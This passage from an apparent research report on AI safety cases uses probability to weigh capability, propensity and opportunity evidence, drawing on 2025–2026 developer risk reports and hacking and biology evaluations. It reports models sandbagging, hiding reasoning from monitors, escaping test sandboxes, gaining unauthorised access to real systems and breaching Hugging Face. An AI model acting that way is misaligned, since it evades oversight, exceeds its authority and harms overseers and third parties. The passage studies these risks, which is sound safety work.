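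In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked with researchers from the British government's AI institute to develop a more detailed inability argument for hacking. They begin with risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They replace each risk model with proxy tasks, mostly hacking exercises, and compare the system's results with a human baseline. They also list *defeaters*, reasons the evidence might not support a claim, so that reviewers can see where the argument could fail. Since nobody can list every attack, they test the easiest ones, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning does not cover new kinds of attack, for which they propose monitoring after release.

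In a summary of its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the AI Security Institute cautions that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold for danger. The testers become less sure that the tasks represent real attacks, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model is not sandbagging. A model just above the threshold also fails nearly as often as one just below it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a failure hardly distinguishes them.

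Since then, models have gained many of the abilities that these arguments depended on them lacking. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in April 2026. Anthropic treats a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones, so it can still argue inability only for novel weapons. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

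Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue first from inability, then from control, and then from trustworthiness. The later arguments still depend partly on inability. An argument from safeguards holds only if the model cannot defeat them, and an argument from good behaviour in tests holds only if the model cannot fake it.

### Partly refuting several conjuncts

A developer who cannot decisively refute any one conjunct can try to cast doubt on all three. If C, P and O are independent and each has a probability of 10%, the probability of danger is 0.1%. Reaching the same figure with evidence against capability alone took a likelihood ratio of 250.

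Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, on its own, take misaligned actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that the team had meant to give three largely independent arguments, from capability, alignment and control, but none was strong enough alone. The capability argument fell short because, he says, models without monitoring can already "do a lot of quite scary things". He thinks the alignment argument almost works, but nobody can rule out rare cases in which something in the context pushes a model out of its normal character. The control argument needed monitoring infrastructure that no leading developer had fully built.

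The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or a model stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For each one, they combined whatever evidence applied. They had moderate confidence in two general findings that counted against most pathways: Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider these findings sufficient on their own.

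Inability had a different role in Anthropic's 2026 reports. The February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues first from experience with earlier models and then from an assessment of the model's alignment. Its third argument is that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. The April *Alignment Risk Update* put the risk from Mythos Preview at very low, but higher than for previous models.

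Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through of the report, explains how it calculates misalignment risk. Anthropic divides misalignment into a known kind, an unknown severe kind that appears across many situations ("pervasive"), and an unknown severe kind that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of these three products.

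| | Pilot report, 2025 | August report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Moderate confidence that the model has no consistent, coherent dangerous goals | Known misalignment occurs; unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely if pervasive, with less confidence about the context-dependent kind |
| Capability | Moderate confidence that the model cannot reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
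| Opportunity | Monitoring and other safeguards, weighed separately for each pathway | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to for unknown pervasive misalignment |
| Overall risk | Very low, but not completely negligible | Low |

Anthropic has already observed the known kind of misalignment, so its argument there depends on the harm being small and on safeguards catching it. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the argument depends mainly on it being very unlikely, because Anthropic is much less sure that safeguards would work.

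The argument that safeguards would work also depends on several claims all being true. For reversible harms inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that monitors could see many of them, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then limit the damage. If each claim had a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be only about 66%.

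METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the 2025 report. Both agreed with its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR's main disagreement, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which Anthropic's evaluations might not reveal. In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. This review was not fully independent, because Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

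### When one fault undermines several arguments

Multiplying 10% by 10% by 10% is correct only if the conjuncts are independent, and a single hidden fault can make them dependent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 2% probability that a model can hide its reasoning from everyone who checks it. If it can, its capability tests, alignment tests and monitoring logs would all look reassuring regardless of the truth. Let C, P and O each have a 90% probability in that case and about 8.4% otherwise. Each conjunct then still has an overall probability of 10%, but the probability of all three is 1.5%, fifteen times the 0.1% that multiplying gives. Nearly all of that 1.5% comes from the 2% of cases with the hidden fault.

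The minimum bound still holds, since the probability of danger remains below 10%. But to claim a probability of 0.1%, an analyst must first show that the probability of a fault of this kind is well below 0.2%, because the fault alone adds 73% of its own probability to the probability of danger.

Anthropic's August report depends heavily on one such claim, that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. For many of the other claims, Anthropic infers that a kind of misalignment is rare because nobody has observed it. This inference works only if Anthropic would have noticed the misalignment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were false.

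thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but applies the same reasoning to the safeguards. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi objects that pervasive misalignment could remain unknown only if detection had already failed, and that safeguards which depend on detection would then probably fail too. The share of harm that safeguards prevent has to be estimated for that case, where it is probably much lower than usual.

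Smaller faults can also matter. Bowman recalls that nobody had been tracking a file-permissions problem at Anthropic until work on the pilot report revealed that two or three of the nine pathways depended on it. In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) also acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. Staff had misunderstood each other about this, which came to light only when METR asked. Readable reasoning supports both the judgement that a model has no dangerous goals and the expectation that monitors would catch it, so a flaw there weakens both the case against P and the case against O.

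Detection has also failed in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, which were supposed to be offline but were connected to the internet through a misconfiguration. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found later while preparing material for METR. These cases make it harder to treat a lack of detected incidents as strong evidence that none occurred, although they don't show that the models have covert capabilities.

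### Several routes to the same harm

Danger, as defined here, concerns a specified route. Refuting a conjunct makes danger improbable by that route and by any other that requires the same condition, but doesn't affect the remaining routes. Suppose a model could take over a company's network either by breaking through its defences or by tricking employees into giving up their passwords. For the break-in, the probabilities are the earlier 20% for capability and 5% for P and O together. For the trick, they are 50% and 2%. Each route then has a 1% probability of danger. For simplicity, assume the two never happen together, so their probabilities add.

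| What the analyst learns | Danger by break-in | Danger by trickery | Danger by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| The model fails three independent break-in tests | 0.0015% | 1% | 1% |
| The model is certainly capable of the break-in | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| The model is certainly capable of both | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The three failures nearly eliminate the danger from break-in but only halve the total, and further break-in tests would lower it very little. The extra route also raises the maximum. Certainty that the model has both capabilities would now bring the total to 7%, compared with 5% when break-in was the only route. An attacker who learns that the model cannot break in may also switch to trickery, which would raise the 2% probability of danger by that route.

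The strength of an inability argument therefore depends on the easiest route left open. In the pilot report, Anthropic was strongly reassured by Opus 4's limits when a pathway required long, reliable and undetected work, and less so for other pathways. One of the nine pathways was leaking Anthropic's own secrets. This would take little sustained effort, so the model's unreliability on long tasks was not much of an obstacle. The August 2026 report lists eight pathways, and leaks are no longer among them.

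Small risks can add up: ten routes with a probability of 0.1% each can give a total of 1%. Goemans and colleagues' template therefore includes an explicit claim that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable together, and this claim needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and reject any universal multiplication of capability, autonomy and access, because different routes to catastrophe need different things. This is an objection to using one set of factors for every route, but the minimum bound still holds for each route separately. They also agree that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of the route that needs it.

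Nobody can be sure that a list of routes is complete. Anthropic argues that its eight pathways are sufficient, and thezvi disagrees. He argues that if a developer lists eight threats and prepares for those eight, success against them is only weak evidence that the defences would work against a ninth. The evidence would be stronger if some of the eight had been kept from the people designing the defences, as researchers hold back part of their data to test a model.

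If every route to danger requires the same conjunct, the probability of that conjunct limits the probability of danger, even by routes nobody has listed. For example, if both network attacks require somebody who wants to harm this company, and the probability that such a person exists is 0.1%, then the probability of danger by either route is at most 0.1%. Evidence that an AI lacks covert capabilities would likewise limit the probability of every kind of sabotage that requires concealment. thezvi doubts that all sabotage does. He points to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where he thinks most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

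## What capability results show, and whether they bear on the other conjuncts

The strongest capability results of 2026 come from hacking. Between April and September, the best published results went from an attack on an undefended simulated network to working exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. In biology, a controlled trial with older models found little sign that they help novices in the laboratory. These results are mainly evidence about C. How far they change the probability of danger depends on whether capable systems are more or less likely to meet P and O.

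### Attacks on simulated networks

The rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones is only weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is more skilled, because two equally skilled versions would show a gap this large in favour of the newer one nearly one time in five. The second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, is better evidence of progress. In April the model got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first, but the newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

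AISI also sets shorter exercises that test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, and then how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later beat that trend. Only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the exercises can no longer show where its limit is.

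C is now close to certain for an attack on a small, undefended network, so further passes barely raise its probability. The same results are much weaker evidence that C holds for a well-defended network. The AI Security Institute itself expects that simulations without defences will soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated attacks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides some of the missing evidence on defended networks. The models it tested completed part of the attacks, in some cases by altering malicious code to get past a computer's defences.

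None of AISI's results bears directly on P or O. A lack of harm can also be only weak evidence of a lack of capability, though sceptics sometimes infer one from the other. The research group Epoch AI reports one such argument, that perhaps people should worry less about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. But if a capable model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, a year without one is 95% likely if the model is capable and 100% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio against the capability is therefore only about 1.05 after a full quiet year, and even closer to 1 after a few quiet weeks.

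### The first model OpenAI rated Critical

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, which no earlier model had done.

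OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

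This evidence covers hardened targets, which The Last Ones left out, so it changes the probability of C for a more serious harm. Its weaknesses are also different, because OpenAI tested its own model and the results on the V8 flaws come from a configuration for approved security work, which gives more access than ordinary users get.

The designation does not change the probability of P or O, and OpenAI does not treat it as a finding that Astra is dangerous. The same announcement states that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. It treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways and requires safeguards for both. In this report's terms, OpenAI raised its estimate of C and argued that it had lowered the probability of O.

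### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which tested capability in misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

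The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

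The headline result, often cited as evidence that AI does not help novices, supports only a weak conclusion because so few participants finished. By a rough calculation from the counts, using the best-fitting completion rates in each case, the result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI had no effect as if it doubled the completion rate. An analyst who had given doubling a 20% probability should lower that to about 9% on this result alone, but by less given the AI group's lead on intermediate steps. Newer models, which the trial did not test, may also help more.

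Like AISI's trial, this one did not test P or O. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and AI models with their safety classifiers turned off, both of which a real attacker would have to find. A convincing failure would support an inability argument, because the participants lacked little except skill. A success would not have shown that any would-be attacker could obtain the laboratory.

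### Capability thresholds as triggers

Developers use capability results mainly to decide when to strengthen their precautions. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay its work if necessary to do so. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a *tripwire*. One of the paper's six examples is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

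Karnofsky's first requirement for a tripwire is that a model with the capability would threaten society if its developer deployed it widely without the protections. Setting a tripwire therefore means assuming that somebody would misuse the model, or that it would misbehave, and that nothing would stop the harm, so it requires no estimate of P or O as they are today. The question is whether the ceiling would be unacceptably high without safeguards, and the promised protections are meant to lower it.

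Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the hacking thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. Four of them show how much the definition of capability varies:

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do (shortened) | Who is using it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out new attacks on hardened targets | Nobody beyond setting a general goal |
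| Amazon, Critical | Help discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | A moderately skilled attacker |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help find and exploit major flaws, or help carry out new strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled attacker for the flaws, a well-resourced expert for the strategies |
| Magic, Critical | Cut the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | An expert attacker |

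A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. Jackson and colleagues also object that developers treat the thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, when the evidence about a capability is nearly always probabilistic. Many thresholds are also defined with words such as "meaningful" or "significant" that leave room for interpretation. More broadly, they argue that "capabilities alone offer an incomplete picture of risk", because the same ability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another.

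This criticism is right about thresholds as measures of risk, but it applies less to thresholds as triggers for precautions. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't measure the probability of a house burning down. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and the formal designation came more than three weeks later. Estimating every conjunct first would have taken longer.

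After the trigger, a developer has the difficult task of deciding how much protection is enough. The capability result doesn't help with this decision, which requires a figure for acceptable risk. If the developer will tolerate a 0.1% probability of danger and the capability is certain, the probability that P and O both hold must be at most 0.1%. If there is a 10% probability that somebody would attempt the attack, the safeguards must work in at least 99% of the cases where somebody does.

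Few developers publish enough for outsiders to check such a calculation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They want developers to pair each capability threshold with a measurable standard for safeguards, and to use a risk model to show that meeting the standard keeps the risk acceptable. They scored written commitments, so a developer may do better in practice than its score suggests. The written commitments still matter, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy.

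Strong safeguards also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that they may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. A trigger that doesn't account for P and O will sometimes disrupt such tasks where the danger was already low.

### Which factors a test score updates

Quantitative risk models try to connect capability results with the other conjuncts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure with six steps:

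1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if a model reached a given score.
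6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the total risk.

In the fifth step, which determines what a test score can change, the experts imagine that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They might then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model is to develop a certain kind of malware. The question assumes that the group exists and has access, so the answer concerns capability. A higher score raises the probability that the group succeeds at this stage, but it doesn't show whether the group would get access.

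Murray and colleagues leave a factor unchanged, whatever the capability score, if something other than the model's ability limits it or if attackers already succeed at a stage more than 85% of the time without AI. They let experts raise the estimated number of attackers and attempts, because a better model may attract less skilled people and make each attack quicker. Here a capability score affects something close to P, although the link comes from expert judgement and not from the benchmark.

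Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success. This omission could matter, because more people will probably try an attack that is more likely to work. In an invented example with two equally probable situations, 10 people try the attack in the first and each has a 1% chance of success, while 30 people try in the second and each has a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 in the first and 1.5 in the second, or 0.8 on average. An analyst who averages the factors separately gets 20 people with a 3% chance each, and so expects only 0.6 successes, which is a quarter too low.

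Jackson and colleagues propose *Bayesian networks*, which represent such connections explicitly. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means that the probability of one depends on the other. When an analyst enters a test result, the network updates every node that the result affects. Where data are scarce, experts supply the starting probabilities. The analyst weights each estimate as if it came from a data set of a certain size, so real data can gradually replace it.

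A small network for the model in the running example has nodes for the test result, capability, P and O together, and danger. If no arrow joins capability to P and O, a pass raises only the probabilities of capability and danger. If an arrow runs from capability to P and O, a pass also changes the probability that P and O hold. An analyst who leaves this arrow out assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that P and O are independent of capability.

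### What happens when the conjuncts are linked

The earlier example gave the model a 20% probability of being capable, and a 5% probability of meeting P and O whether or not it was capable. The table keeps both overall figures and changes only how capability relates to P and O. In the middle column, capable systems are more likely to be disposed to do harm and in a position to do it. In the last column, developers guard capable systems more closely, so those systems are less likely to meet P and O.

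| | No link | Capable systems likelier to meet P and O | Capable systems guarded more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and O, if capable (the ceiling) | 5% | 15% | 2% |
| P and O, if incapable | 5% | 2.5% | 5.75% |
| P and O, overall | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Danger before any test | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Danger after one pass | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Danger after three passes | 4.98% | 14.9% | 1.99% |

Three passes multiply the probability of danger by almost 5 in every column, as the earlier formula requires, but the result is still more than seven times as high in the middle column as in the last. The passes also change the overall probability of P and O from 5% to about 15% in the middle column and to 2% in the last. The tests contain no direct evidence about P and O. This probability changes because the passes show that the model belongs to the capable group, for which P and O were more probable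 from the start in the middle column and less probable in the last.

An analyst who estimates C and "P and O" separately and multiplies the estimates will get 1% in all three cases, which is wrong in the second and third even before the first test. The separate estimates still set a limit. If every system that meets P and O is also capable, all of the 5% falls within the 20%, which gives a ceiling of 25%. At the other extreme, no capable system meets P and O, and the ceiling is zero. To choose a figure between 0 and 25%, an analyst needs reasons to expect a link in one direction or the other.

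### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why more capable systems are riskier. The first, which concerns P, is that a system that can do complex reasoning without writing it down is more likely to deceive its developers strategically without being caught or corrected in training. Redwood Research also expects future gains to come increasingly from methods that make such deception more likely, such as long training that rewards success on extended tasks.

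A second reason concerns O. People do not yet give AI systems much power in high-stakes settings, mostly because the systems are not good enough. They limit what the systems can access and check the output where mistakes would be serious. More capable systems would do more valuable work, so people would run more of them, with wider permissions and less supervision.

Redwood Research's remaining reason is that a more capable system would be better at sabotage, at escaping control and at gaining power after escaping. Most of this is already part of C, the condition that the system is capable of the harm. An analyst who assumed C and then counted this reason again as a link between C and the other conjuncts would raise the ceiling twice for the same fact. The exception is escaping control, which also affects whether safeguards hold.

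Redwood Research roughly estimates the total risk for developers that make no special effort against hidden misalignment. Systems that triple the speed of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, rising to about 5% at ten times the speed and about 25% at full automation of AI research. These are one researcher's guesses, described as very uncertain. Because they do not separate the contributions of C, P and O, they cannot show how much the ceiling rises. They do suggest that someone who expects all three to rise together should not apply estimates of P and O for weaker systems to stronger ones.

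In misuse, attackers' choices also link capability to the other conditions, because a person who wants to break into a network has more reason to use a model that can do it. Publishing a test result may have the same effect, since attackers can learn from it which model to choose. Publication would then change P, apart from anything the result reveals about the model.

### Reasons to expect a lower ceiling

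Developers add safeguards as models become more capable, and the if-then commitments are meant to make them do so. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, trained the model to refuse more requests, and added monitors that can stop a task. In a test that tried to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths.

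Persistent attackers would reduce this advantage. If five attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 36% of the time and past Sol's 93% of the time, so the chance would be only about three fifths lower with Astra. OpenAI has other layers of protection that might catch somebody who keeps trying, so neither calculation gives the probability of O.

Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests of disposition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The more capable model behaved better in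 both tests, contrary to what Redwood Research's first reason would suggest.

Two models from one company cannot establish a trend, and OpenAI worked hard to improve Astra's behaviour after Sol. The comparison shows that P need not rise with capability when a developer works on it. It doesn't show what would have happened without that work, which is the case Redwood Research's estimates describe.

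OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to put incriminating information there. It could also underperform in an evaluation without being noticed when instructed to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary text, and the worrying results come mostly from tests where OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. Even so, better behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model is better at concealing its reasons. The measured fall in P could be partly real and partly due to the tests detecting less.

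Close guarding also does not cover open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's access limits or monitoring. In July 2026, AISI reported that one such model trailed the leading models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The guarded model may keep its ceiling of 2% while an open one reaches the same capability a few months later with a much higher ceiling.

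The link may therefore be positive for some routes to harm and negative for others, a difference that a single figure for P and O would hide. The evidence from Astra makes a lower ceiling plausible for misuse of a closely guarded model. The considerations about access suggest a higher ceiling for unauthorised action inside a company that gives its best model wide permissions.

### How capability can create opportunity

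Hacking ability makes O hard to separate from C, because many of the safeguards around AI systems are software. Developers test models in *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer and the internet. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, and the same skill could help it get past some of its own restraints. Containment that works on one model can therefore fail on a later model that is better at hacking.

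Models have already escaped from restricted environments during testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an early version of Mythos that escaped a constrained environment and then posted about its success on public websites. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a test environment on their way to breaching Hugging Face. The testers had not given these models internet access, and the models obtained it by hacking.

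The analyst can account for this in the ceiling by estimating O for a capable system from the start. An analyst who asks whether the sandbox would hold, without specifying the model, may answer with weaker models in mind. It is better to ask whether it would hold against a model that can take over a well-defended network. This will often give a higher O, and so a higher ceiling.

C is a yes-or-no condition, but ability comes in degrees. Some capable models are just able to take over the network, while others could also defeat the monitoring around them. Suppose that 10% of capable models are in the stronger group and each has a 20% probability of meeting both P and O. The other 90% each have a probability of about 3.3%, so the average is 5%. Passing a test that any capable model can pass leaves the ceiling at 5%, but passing one that only the stronger group can pass raises it to 20%, even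 though the test measures only hacking skill.

Such a result is evidence about O even for someone who already knows that the model is capable, so it is not one-conjunct evidence as defined earlier. Extreme capability results can therefore matter more than a long series of ordinary passes. An analyst can deal with this by defining the harm more narrowly, or by dividing C into levels and estimating P and O for each.

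### Tests that also reveal disposition

A test can show what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, if the testers leave it some choice. In The Last Ones, a model that attacks the network is following instructions, so the attack doesn't show that it would exceed them. If a model is asked to fix a program and instead breaks into a neighbouring system, it shows both that it has the skill and that it will exceed its instructions.

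Suppose the analyst is certain that a model is capable, and puts the probability of P and O at 5%. During a test, the model goes beyond what the testers authorised. If 30% of dangerous models would do this, compared with 10% of capable but harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 3. Of 1,000 capable models, 50 would be dangerous and 15 of these would exceed their authority, as would 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The test result therefore raises the probability of danger from 5% to 15 out of 110, or about 14%.

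In odds, the calculation is 1/19 × 3 = 3/19. An observation that most dangerous models would not produce therefore nearly triples the probability of danger. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to 32%. An observation three times as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one would instead lower the 5% to about 1.7%.

A report that contains only a score omits this information. Testers who record every successful attack as a pass, however the model achieved it, mix evidence whose ratio for P and O is 1 with evidence whose ratio is 3. An analyst needs the transcript, or at least a separate note of whether the model stayed within its instructions.

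The ratio of 3 in this example applies to P and O together, and a test of disposition alone would have less effect. Suppose the 5% is the product of a 25% probability that the capable model would attempt the harm and a 20% probability that it would then have the opportunity. Evidence with a ratio of 3 for P raises the first figure from 25% to 50%, and the probability of danger to 10%. Even if further tests made the disposition certain, the probability of danger would not exceed 20%, because those tests would not show whether the safeguards would stop the attempt.

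## What propensity tests and evidence about opportunity show

The 20% limit in the last example is also a ceiling, this time on evidence about disposition. The earlier proof works for any of the three conjuncts. If a result E bears only on propensity, then:

Pr(D | E) ≤ Pr(C and O | P)

Propensity evidence therefore cannot raise the probability of danger above the probability that a system disposed to do the harm would also have the ability and the opportunity. In the running example, C started at 20%, and the 5% for P and O can be the product of 25% and 20%. If all three are independent, the capability tests change the other ceilings as follows:

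| | Before any test (C is 20%) | After three capability passes (C is 99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 1% | 4.98% |
| Most that propensity evidence alone can produce | 4% | 19.9% |
| Most that opportunity evidence alone can produce | 5% | 24.9% |

The same finding about disposition adds more to the probability of danger once the capability is established. The earlier evidence, with a ratio of 3 for P, doubles that probability in both columns, which adds one percentage point in the first and about five in the second.

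For hacking, the second column is now the realistic one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened without planting a route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had automated protection but no security team, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Where nobody is watching the network, though, most of the remaining uncertainty about danger concerns P and O.

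### Measuring a propensity

Testers usually measure a propensity by counting how often a model does something, such as flattering its user, across a set of prompts. The count depends on which prompts they chose, and it can confuse a model that won't do something with one that can't. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a measure that separates the model's tendency from the demands of each question. They start from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which gives the probability that someone answers a question correctly as:

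Pr(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. As ability increases, the probability rises towards 100% and never falls.

A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves, one rising and one falling:

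Pr(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and the model does well if θ lies in the band between l and u. The formula replaces a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, so the curve is steeper for narrow bands. It also sets A to 1/σ(a′r)², so the probability of success is exactly 1 in the middle of the band and roughly one half at each end. For the gamble, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. If a is 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time.

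The width of the band depends on the question's stakes. A model that slightly prefers red will wrongly pick a red pot containing $100 over a blue one containing $101, but only a much stronger preference would make it pick the red pot if the blue one contained $200. If a question has no upper limit, the second curve drops out and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability, which treats a capability as a trait that nobody can have too much of.

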